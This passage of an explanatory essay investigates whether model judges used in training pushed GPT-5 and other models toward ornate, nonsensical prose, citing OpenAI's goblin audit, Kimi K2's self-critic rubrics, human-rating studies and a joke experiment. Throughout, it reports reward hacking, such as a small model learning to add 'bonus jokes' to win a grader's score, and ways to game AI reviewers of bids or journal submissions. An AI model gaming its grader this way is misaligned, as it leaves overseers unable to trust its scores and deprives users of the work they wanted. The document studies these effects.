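Heilig's practical worry was about agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. He told AFP that the more aesthetics comes into play, the more people will have "agents that seem irrational to us human beings". For example, an agent that reads forty bids for a building contract has to decide which deserve a closer look. If a few nonsensical but fine-sounding sentences improve a bid's chances, the agent will sometimes reject the better builder, and nothing in the prices or plans will explain the choice to the agent's owner.

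Shevlin pointed to academic journals that use language models to review submissions. He thought the effect could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation".

Other research raises concerns about such reviewing, though it measured general reliability rather than the effect of nonsense. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model judged surveys of scientific literature, some written by people and some by AI. The model agreed moderately with the experts on whether a survey covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but it struggled to tell good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. The experts ranked the human surveys first. On overall usefulness, the model's judgments gave the human surveys an Elo rating (a chess rating, like Glicko) of 310, against 2,490 for those by GPT-5.2. On the usual scale, a gap that large means the model would almost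 never prefer the human survey.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* used 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas to test model judges, leading reward models and several statistical measures of novelty. None came close to reproducing the experts' judgement. The model judges did especially badly because they gave nearly every idea the same middling mark. A journal using such scores could still be manipulated, even though no trick would move a score very far. If an editor ranks submissions by score and most are almost tied, a tiny bonus for the right kind of phrase can decide which papers go forward.

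Nonsense sometimes lowers the score GPT gives an argument, so an author who wanted that bonus could write twenty versions of the abstract, have the same model score each one privately, and submit the one that scored highest. A journal that used a publicly available model as its reviewer could not see the other nineteen.

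## What developers have disclosed about rewards for style, 2025 and 2026

Heilig showed that GPT-5 overrates literary nonsense when acting as a judge. This weakness could have shaped GPT-5's own fiction only if OpenAI trained the model on scores from a judge with a similar weakness. OpenAI has not disclosed what it used to score GPT-5's stories in training, so outsiders must rely on the company's brief general descriptions, press reports, and what OpenAI and a Chinese competitor have disclosed about rewarding style in other cases.

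### What is public about GPT-5

A developer usually releases a system card with a new model. The card describes the model's safety tests and, more briefly, how the company made it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it trained the model on public text from the internet, material from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI also says it used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning versions to think before they answer.

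This description fits nearly every theory of GPT-5's prose. The human trainers could have written stories for the model to imitate, or ranked its drafts, and a model judge could have scored those drafts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI repeats the passage almost word for word in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest generation in Heilig's March test.

Around the time of GPT-5's launch, The Information, a subscription technology news site, published "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon" by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises the site's reporting, OpenAI was relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI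 also used the verifier for the model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

If the report is right, OpenAI had an automatic judge of creative writing in the months before GPT-5 came out, which is most of what the third link requires. Readers of the original reporting understood the verifier to be a language model that grades another model's answers and checks them against various sources. Looking things up would help a judge catch a false date in an essay or a misquoted theorem in a proof. A judge of fiction has no such source to consult when deciding whether a comparison makes sense, such as one between "in a moment" and a dress without buttons.

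The report relies on unnamed sources, and The Decoder does not say whether the verifier scored GPT-5's stories, what instructions it followed, or how much its scores counted relative to other rewards. According to the leaks, GPT-5's progress was modest and mostly in programming, mathematics and following complex instructions, so creative writing may have been a small part of the training, whether people or AI judged it.

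The Information reported in "Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5" that the improvements in an earlier OpenAI reasoning model largely vanished when researchers turned it into the chat version of o3, according to two people who worked on it. That problem would give OpenAI a reason to want a reward for ordinary conversation and prose.

### How Kimi K2 grades its own writing

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was much more open. In July 2025, weeks before GPT-5's release, it described how its new model, Kimi K2, judged its own responses to open-ended prompts during training, including creative writing prompts.

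Moonshot used model judges even before reinforcement learning began. It had an earlier model, K1.5, and several specialised models write candidate responses, then had models or people decide which were good enough for K2 to imitate. It also trained K2 on public and in-house preference datasets so that K2 would be a competent judge from the start.

K2 then acted as the "actor", writing several responses to a prompt, and as the "critic", comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranking them. Training used the result as the reward. The blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains the loop and quotes the five rubrics Moonshot made public.

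| Rubric | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | A concise response that fully meets the user's request |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Natural, coherent dialogue, with relevant observations and a suitable tone |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Attention to the task, without flattery or remarks about the request itself |
| Initial praise | No opening compliment to the user or the question |
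| Explicit justification | No sentence explaining why the response is good |

The last two are meant to prevent reward hacking. Self-praise in a response gives the critic an argument for a high mark, and the planted-bias experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that a small model readily learns to praise itself when this is rewarded.

None of the five rubrics calls for metaphor or literary depth, and a critic that followed the first one would mark down ornament. However, Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of prompt, which the company did not publish. Moonshot also let K2 weigh most of the rubrics against its existing preferences, so K2's judgment of a story depends a good deal on those preferences.

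The update itself uses differences within a group, as DeepSeek's does. For a prompt $x$, K2 writes $K$ responses. Response $y_i$ earns a reward $r(x, y_i)$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the group's average. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the responses:

$$\left( r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^2$$

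Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gave the response before the update, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability after it, and $\tau$ is a positive number that makes each change smaller as it increases. The bracket is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by $e^{(r - \bar r)/\tau}$. With a made-up $\tau$ of 0.5, the target probability for a story that scored 0.1 above its group's average would be about 22% higher than before, since $e^{0.2}$ is 1.22. The formula measures change from the previous version of the model, not the original, so it slows the drift in each round without limiting the total.

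Moonshot also cut off and penalised any response that exceeded a length limit for its type of task, which stops K2 from winning comparisons by writing more. It mixed hand-picked examples of good text into the training to keep K2 from forgetting them. For creative writing, it started with a high sampling temperature so that K2 would try varied approaches, then lowered it because too much randomness made the results unreliable.

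The most ambitious safeguard for K2 was to keep training its critic throughout on the model's attempts at problems with checkable answers, in the hope that this would improve the critic's judgement of everything else. This might help the critic detect a contradiction in an essay. It's less obvious that it would help the critic detect an empty metaphor, because mathematics problems don't require that skill. The actor and the critic are also the same model, a weakness that a separate judge could avoid. If K2 can't tell a meaningful image from one that only sounds meaningful, its critic will miss the same mistakes that its actor makes.

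Moonshot acknowledged that its rules against hedging and its preference for clear, single answers may lead K2 to sound confident when a question is ambiguous. That fault is much milder than incoherence, but it arose in the way Heilig proposed for GPT-5, from what a model judge was instructed to reward.

By the end of July 2025, K2 was first on EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard. The blog post credits the rubrics, arguing that a few tightly defined rules leave less room for reward hacking. K2 also won 85% of its creative writing comparisons on another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. But models judged both contests, so K2 would have done well whether it had learned to write better or learned what model judges like. In mid-July, after more than 3,000 blind votes from human users, K2 was the top open model and fifth overall on Chatbot Arena. Those votes covered whatever the users chose to ask,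 and only some of that was fiction.

DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on an earlier model's preferences. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* therefore overstates the contrast with Moonshot when it says that DeepSeek kept model evaluation out of every stage of R1's post-training for fear of reward hacking. By the summer of 2025, both of these leading Chinese developers had used AI judgement in rewards for open-ended answers, which makes it less surprising that OpenAI might have done the same.

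### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026 OpenAI published a detailed investigation of its models' frequent use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The investigation is the best evidence of how the company's rewards can affect a model's choice of words.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check for both words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this very alarming, but the company looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

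This time OpenAI found a clue in the personalities that ChatGPT users can choose from. One of them, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had merely picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

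That didn't show that training was responsible, because an instruction to be playful could by itself lead to more mentions of goblins, and OpenAI accepts that the instruction partly explains the quirkiness. The company therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards given during reinforcement learning to responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those given to responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

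Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that the goblins came from easier or more playful tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the bonus. It would take at least 21 datasets to produce that percentage. If there were exactly 21, and each was equally likely to go either way, a result at least this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 75 tries.

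The comparison can't show whether the goblins themselves raised the scores. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" or "nuisance" in the same response and scoring it again, but its account doesn't describe such a test. Either way, if goblins appear mostly in responses that score well, training will make the model write about them more often.

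### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common in ordinary conversations. To find out why, the company tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the instruction. The rate was much lower without it, but both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the instruction tripled from 1% of responses to 3%, mentions without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%.

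OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the style over from one setting to the other. It also described a loop that could make this worse. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. The company then uses some of the model's responses as examples for a later round of training by imitation, and the next model learns the habit from them. When OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate in context.

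This is a documented parallel to Heilig's suggestion that one version can pass its taste to the next, though the mechanism is different. Heilig had in mind models that judge one another's work, while the goblins could be passed on through the texts themselves, even if later judges neither rewarded nor penalized them.

It also adds to the possible causes of GPT-5's metaphors, because a habit in fiction can come from rewards for other kinds of output. OpenAI could have rewarded vivid comparisons in explanations or a lively tone in conversation, and the model could have carried that style into its stories even though nobody had scored it there.

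To end the habit, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data that contained the creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. OpenAI's employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction telling it not to mention the creatures. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

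OpenAI doesn't explain why its model first started putting goblins in its playful responses. Some users remembered seeing them as early as April 2025, well before GPT-5.1.

### What an equivalent study of metaphor would need

The goblin study is OpenAI's audit of its own records, which outsiders can't repeat, and its main comparison is a correlation. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so any later decline could come from either change. The fall in goblin mentions after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality is even less informative, since the setting that produced two-thirds of them no longer existed. Even so, the evidence is much stronger than anything public about GPT-5's fiction, because it includes the actual rewards and identifies the one that favoured the habit.

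The case doesn't establish that a model judge was responsible. OpenAI doesn't explain what produced the Nerdy score. A model probably did, because a simple program can't measure how playful and wise a response is. But it could have been a reward model trained on people's ratings, in which case the taste for creatures might have started with those people. The case does confirm that OpenAI used a reward for style in reinforcement learning and that the reward had an effect nobody at the company intended.

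No developer has published an equivalent study of incoherent metaphor. It would be harder because empty metaphors have no word in common that investigators could search for, as OpenAI's did with "goblin". Expert readers would first have to mark the failed metaphors in a sample of GPT-5's training drafts, without seeing the reward scores. OpenAI could then compare drafts of the same story, as it did with the goblins, to see whether those with more failed metaphors had earned higher rewards. A few hundred prompts might be enough, and OpenAI could still do this for GPT-5 if it kept its records.

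### What OpenAI has said about writing since GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has offered a simpler explanation for bad prose in a later model, GPT-5.2. At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked him about complaints that the model's writing was "unwieldy". He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he blamed a decision to put coding and reasoning first. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025.

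Altman's answer suggests that OpenAI put its limited resources into skills with checkable answers and neglected writing, so the prose declined. Neglect is a different fault from a bad reward for writing, but the two could easily go together, since a company that paid little attention to writing might well have left the scoring to a model judge without checking it. Neglect explains clumsy or dense prose better than it explains an elaborate comparison between a microphone screen and a dentist's visit. The complaints Altman was answering were also about writing in general, and about a different model from the one Heilig read in August.

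The Decoder describes GPT-4.5, the model he used for comparison, as the result of an attempt to improve on GPT-4o that ran into trouble with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI was developing its reasoning models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, at the same time. If the older model wrote better, some part of the later training may have made the writing worse. That is compatible with Heilig's explanation, but also with too much training on code.

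Altman's concession also matches the view of Surge AI's professional writers more closely than the results from Mazur's model graders, which ranked GPT-5.2 near the top for fiction.

OpenAI's claims for its newest models are mostly about work. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company promises clear, well-structured documents that match the user's writing style and avoid unnecessary repetition. It reports results in fields from coding to cybersecurity but lists no benchmark for fiction or prose. It also says it used GPT-5.4 to grade rival models' answers on a health benchmark, adjusting for length. OpenAI was therefore still using a model judge from the generation that had overrated Heilig's nonsense, though the standards for grading health answers are much firmer than those for fiction.

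Sudowrite, which sells writing software to novelists, added GPT-6 Astra to its product that month. In *New AI Model* (2026), the company said it expected the model to keep a story consistent across chapters and found that its prose "sounds a bit more human than prior GPTs". This was an early impression from a company that was selling the new feature, and Sudowrite cautioned that it still had much to learn about the model's long fiction.

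OpenAI released a further version in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as "a new standard for professional work", with sections on office documents, web design and code. At the launch, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritise this in upcoming releases. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he thought GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", even where that differs from what the user wants. He was writing about tasks in general, not stories, and he inferred the grader from the model's behaviour, as Heilig had done fifteen months earlier.

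## Whether human readers are taken in too, 2026

Mowshowitz and Heilig inferred from a model's behaviour that it had been trained with an AI grader. That inference works only if human approval would have produced different behaviour. Several critics of the early 2025 stories had blamed human approval, and Scott Alexander developed that explanation further in May 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten essay that praised nostalgebraist's catalogue of tricks.

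### Easy tricks for untrained readers

Alexander considers a model that has little capacity for complex ideas but is under a lot of pressure to impress. He thinks R1 and OpenAI's experimental model probably tried out various styles while people with minimal training rated the results. Such a model, he argues, learns a few simple tricks that work on those readers. It can memorise 20 or 30 words that sound good, learn to join something concrete to something abstract, and scatter the results through a story. His invented example is "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary for half a second, until the reader realises it means nothing.

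Alexander compares this to a school exam. A Kenyan writer, tired of hearing that he sounds like ChatGPT, had described the English composition paper that children sat at the end of primary school. They had forty minutes, and their mark out of 40 could decide whether they got into a good secondary school. Their teachers told them to open with a proverb and show a wide vocabulary, so they wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked" and filled exercise books with lists of "wow words". The writer attributed the style to a formal way of teaching English. Alexander adds that the children had limited English and a strong need to sound clever, and that the examiners had limited English too.

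Limited capacity explains R1's prose better than GPT-5's. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size, but the model is presumably far larger than R1 and is certainly more capable. A model that can control a paragraph word by word, as GPT-5 did for Mollick, doesn't need a stock of 30 words, and words like "echo" and "whisper" had largely disappeared from its writing. But in Heilig's examples GPT-5 still joins the abstract to the concrete, giving a language teeth and calling a phrase a dress. If limited capacity were the main cause, that habit should have faded too.

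The exam comparison still holds despite this objection, because what gets written depends on the marker as well as the candidate. A novelist sitting the same paper for the same marker, with the same school place at stake, would still put in wow words, though probably fresher ones. A more capable model could also be better at discovering what impresses its grader. But this version of the argument requires only an easily impressed grader, which could be a model. Alexander says that human raters were "likely", and DeepSeek took at least some of R1's training preferences from an earlier model.

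Alexander is also explaining bad taste more than nonsense. He thinks the line in OpenAI's story about protagonists cut from whole cloth basically makes sense, and grates only because the model does the same thing every few sentences. In his view, poor taste means overusing the easiest tricks that everyone naturally likes, as in children's pictures full of rainbows and smiling animals. That doesn't explain an incoherent image like the dress without buttons. Human approval could explain it only if the people approving don't notice, or don't mind, that the sentence means nothing.

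### Votes cast in seconds

Surge AI thinks many people don't notice when ornate fiction is incoherent, because visitors to LMArena, the site behind the Chatbot Arena rankings, often spend only a few seconds comparing two answers before they vote. Surge says quick voting favours confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrasing, since coherence and restraint take longer to judge. The company has seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. It says casual users miss such inconsistencies and reward prose that looks impressive.

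Surge gives no figures for how long people take or how many errors they miss. Its description is still plausible, and an eyeball kick suits a reader who only glances at the page. Hasty reading also matters for training, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward for GPT-4o, and users can click without finishing a story.

### Prose that people enjoy

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, offer another account of how human approval shapes machine-written fiction. They define kitsch as work that has the surface features of art but is made for mass appeal rather than to express something an artist wanted to say. They take three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: kitsch appeals to stock emotions such as love or nostalgia, presents its subject in a competent, conventional form that anyone can recognise at once, and adds nothing to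 what people already associate with that subject. A fridge magnet of the Eiffel Tower, for example, only reminds its owner of Paris.

They argue that language models have no artistic intention of their own and that their training leads almost inevitably to kitsch. Learning to predict the next token rewards common continuations, so the style and themes come out conventional. Training on human ratings then steers the model towards whatever most people like.

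To test whether readers see AI fiction as kitsch, researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a short premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In a pilot study, 60 people recruited online chose the kitschier story in each pair. The AI stories received 50.7% of the 485 votes, but participants' written comments showed that they meant very different things by "kitsch". In the main study, 101 readers therefore chose one of four definitions of kitsch before casting 505 votes.

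| Chosen definition of kitsch | Readers | Votes calling the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |

Only the top two definitions match the scholarly ones, and readers who chose them mostly found the AI stories kitschier. Across all four groups, 67% of the votes on enjoyment went to the AI story. Among readers who equated kitsch with ease of reading, a statistical model estimated an 80% chance of preferring the AI story if they had called it kitschier, and a 52% chance if they had called the human story kitschier.

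This is good evidence that ordinary readers like what GPT-4o writes. It isn't evidence that human ratings made GPT-4o write that way, because the study didn't compare it with a model trained without them. The study also doesn't test Surge's point about haste, because each reader took an average of 22 minutes to read five pairs, or roughly 5,000 words, which is close to an ordinary reading speed.

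The larger difficulty is that these stories have the opposite fault from Heilig's examples. In one of them, a father slumps in an armchair with a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion, while the memory of the accident is a "jagged knife twisting deeper with every breath". The image is a cliché, but its meaning is clear. Klinge and colleagues explain the appeal of kitsch partly by hedonic fluency, the finding that people like things more when they can process them easily. If that is true of the people who rate AI fiction, their approval should push a model towards familiar images like the knife and away from puzzling ones like the dress without buttons.

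A defender of the human-approval explanation could reply that "'In a moment' is a dress without buttons" is also easy to process if the reader doesn't stop to think about it, because it is short, grammatical and made of common words. Someone skimming may register an elegant comparison and move on. The explanation therefore depends on voters being hurried, as Surge describes, rather than reading at the pace of the people in the kitsch study.

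### Writers and general readers

Experts and ordinary readers had disagreed about AI writing for some time. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies, all of models now long out of date. Average readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, while literary critics ranked the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. Klinge and colleagues note that readers liked the AI poems because they were more straightforward.

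Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how trained writers and lay readers judge human and AI writing. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same task. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

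When the models worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. They preferred the AI passage 62% of the time when the models had received further training on the complete works of the author they were imitating. In later interviews, many of the writers said they had lost confidence in their own taste. Lay readers preferred the AI passages in both conditions.

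The reversal fits poorly with Alexander's emphasis on low capacity. Further training on an author's books doesn't make a model larger, yet it was enough to win over most of these judges. The prose that experts dislike therefore seems to be a default that models acquire in training, not the best they can write. The further training also worked by imitating good books, which involves no judge, human or AI.

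Lay readers and writers also gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, or said a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice and whether an image served the passage's meaning. Lay ratings would therefore probably do little to discourage meaningless metaphors, since few lay readers check what a metaphor contributes. But because these readers value clarity, they have no obvious reason to favour obscure prose either.

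*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which appears to draw on some of the same material, reports how much readers agreed on writing quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained writers scored 0.41 and the 516 general readers scored 0.08. Votes with such low agreement can still train a reward model. When thousands of people disagree for individual reasons, their differences largely cancel out, leaving any slight preference they share. In this experiment, general readers shared a mild preference for the AI's prose, choosing it in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

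### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary experts don't always agree about which metaphors make sense. In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife. The magazine *Granta* published the story. The regional judge, Sharma Taylor, called Nazir's language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative", according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

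Lincoln Michel, who had criticized OpenAI's story the year before, wondered in *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* how such writing could win praise for its "lyrical precision". He quoted a description of a man who shrugs as men do "when feeling places a hand on the neck and says be still", and asked which feeling it was. In another sentence, a grove of trees releases its breath "like a last stitch drawn through a wound that had finally decided to close". Michel objected that the wound decides to close while someone is still sewing it up.

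Some of Michel's examples make more sense than he thought. In one, a woman who works in a village rum shop "had the kind of walking that made benches become men." The line could describe idle drinkers who sit as still as the benches until she passes, though Michel mocked it by giving it a crude sexual meaning. The stitch is harder to defend, but a last stitch does bring both pain and relief, which suits a moment when danger has passed.

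Michel also reported that when he complained that the sentences in OpenAI's story carried no meaning, some readers admitted the images made no sense but told him they didn't care. Such readers would reward nonsense no matter how long they had to think about it.

Michel was inclined to believe that AI had written Nazir's story, as were many people online. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) reports that the detection program Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two other writers' winning stories since 2012 as at least partly AI-made. Kejera, whose story was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, warned that such programs are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. *Granta* asked Claude, which answered that the story "almost certainly" involved AI.

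The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then investigated. It interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It decided against detection software, partly because the tools can't provide conclusive evidence by themselves. On 22 June its director-general, Farook (2026), announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries. *Granta* had meanwhile ended its partnership with the prize. Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, reported that later in the year a Zimbabwean winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing was similarly accused and cleared.

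Nazir said that the story grew out of memories of walking past rum shops on his way to school. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone. He could see only a few lines at a time, so he refined each one before moving on. This way of working puts the effort into individual lines, which were also the focus of both the praise and the mockery.

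The case removes one objection to the human-approval explanation, that no serious reader would reward metaphors like these. A person wrote them, and experienced judges thought them the best in the competition. Haste doesn't fully explain the decision, because at least seven people read each winning story over several rounds. Kejera thinks haste matters at the start, when first readers, often volunteers, must get through hundreds of stories, but that it makes them prefer stories that get to the point within two paragraphs. That preference gives them no reason to favour obscure images.

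It also suggests that the style could arise without a judge. If people write and publish prose of this kind, a model can learn it by predicting text, before anyone scores its drafts. Post-training would then only have to make the style more frequent.

### R1 and V3, two models from one base

The evidence so far shows what people will tolerate or enjoy, but it doesn't compare their taste with a model's on the same stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and elsewhere, made that comparison. It tested whether models trained to reason write better fiction. The researchers made 60 pairs of stories from 20 premises, comparing R1 with DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair blind and chose the story they preferred. A panel of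 three open models, tuned to match human ratings of older stories, scored the same texts.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the first model | Pairs in which the model judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| R1 against V3 | 42.9% | 95% |

The bottom row is the most useful for choosing between the two explanations. R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model and differ mainly in their post-training. If R1's post-training had made its stories more pleasing to people, these readers should have preferred them. Instead, they slightly preferred V3's, while the model judge chose R1's in 19 pairs out of 20. R1 got 61.4% of the readers' votes for provoking emotion but only 39.3% for engagement. This roughly matches what critics had said about its fiction, that it tries for an effect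 in every line and soon becomes tiring.

The students disagreed so much that none of the overall preferences was statistically significant. Any two students chose the same story only slightly more often than chance, and one voted for the reasoning models 80% of the time, another 37%. With 20 pairs per comparison, the study could miss even a fairly large difference in quality. The result for R1 is compatible with a modest human preference for it, but hardly with one as strong as the judge's.

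The judge's near-unanimity also overstates how strongly it favoured R1. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and authenticity, and R1 led by only about 0.2 points on average. A judge with a small but consistent bias picks its favourite in nearly every comparison, whereas seven people with strong but different tastes split almost evenly. However, when training only compares drafts, the consistency of the judge's preference matters more than its strength.

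The researchers looked for features of the stories that could explain the panel's scores. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 write sentences of almost the same length, so sentence length can't explain the preference for R1 over V3. The reasoning models' stories were also less predictable token by token, as measured by one of the judging models, so the panel wasn't simply favoring familiar text. A preference for either unlikely phrases or originality would produce this pattern, and the researchers can't tell which it was because nobody checked whether the phrases made sense.

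These seven students do not represent hurried, untrained raters well. The researchers chose them from 70 applicants for their English and experience reviewing stories, and their typical time per pair ranged from about two to seven minutes. People clicking through an app might have preferred R1. The judges in this experiment also did not train either of the models they assessed.

### Which findings separate the two explanations

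| Finding | If human approval shaped the prose | If model judges shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Critics find the prose ornate and repetitive | Expected | Expected |
| General readers enjoy AI prose that is easy to follow | Expected for GPT-4o's clear sentiment, but not for GPT-5's obscure images | Neutral |
| Prize judges praised metaphors that Michel found nonsensical | Shows that people can reward them | Neutral |
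| Readers slightly preferred V3 to R1, and a model judge strongly preferred R1 | Unexpected, unless the raters were in a hurry | Expected |
| GPT models scored Heilig's nonsense above plain text | Unclear until people rate the same texts | Expected |

The bottom two rows favour model judges as the source of the style, though neither is decisive. The comparison of R1 and V3 counts against careful human readers as the source of R1's style, and the liking for easy prose makes them an unlikely source of GPT-5's. Hurried readers remain a serious possibility, and their clicks are the cheapest for a company to collect.

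Kimi K2 is known to have learned to write partly from its own judgments of its drafts. Surge's professional writers often found its creative work strained, citing the phrase "prognosticative pastry", as one would expect if Heilig's explanation is right. But one of Surge's expert judges said a story by the later Kimi 2.5 didn't make sense at first but turned out to be creative and original. A few examples from one family of models aren't enough to establish how often training with a model judge leads to strained writing.

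Human and model judges may differ more in how they respond to extra time than in taste. People who fall for an empty phrase in half a second should do better with five minutes, unless they don't care what sentences mean. Heilig's GPT judges still preferred nonsense when they had reasoning steps to reconsider. An experimenter could show people Heilig's graded texts for either three seconds or three minutes and compare their scores with the models'. If only the hurried scores resembled the models', careful human ratings would be a remedy, but if both did, replacing model judges with people would change little.

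Even this would not show whether GPT-5 was trained on the judgments of people or of models. Hurried people and model judges may reward the same surface features, in which case either could have led to the same sentences, and a company may well have used both. Model judges also absorb human taste, so a preference for empty metaphors could begin with users skimming on their phones and reach the next model through a model judge.

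## Tests of what judges reward and whether training causes it, 2025 to late 2026

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-5 with a different reward, but several teams have trained smaller models to write and examined the results. Some teams used AI judges' scores as the reward and others used reward models fitted to people's choices, so the results also bear on whether human approval could have produced the same prose.

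### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest of these experiments. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote jokes, and its only reward was the score GPT-4.1 gave them.

At first, the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 only to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. They then switched to a longer rubric that also gave marks for originality. The scores rose steadily, and Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. A joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

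In a third prompt, the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 for a single humour score but told it to consider originality. After a few hours of training, Qwen produced a long joke that begins with a cat and a laser pointer. It goes on to a talking cat, a firing, wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. The experimenters didn't find it funny, and pointed out that they had never prompted Qwen to be "absurd" or "oddly profound".

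The jokes changed when the scoring prompt changed, which is good evidence that the judge's scoring caused the incoherence. But no panel of readers rated the jokes, and absurdity is less of a fault in a joke than in a short story.

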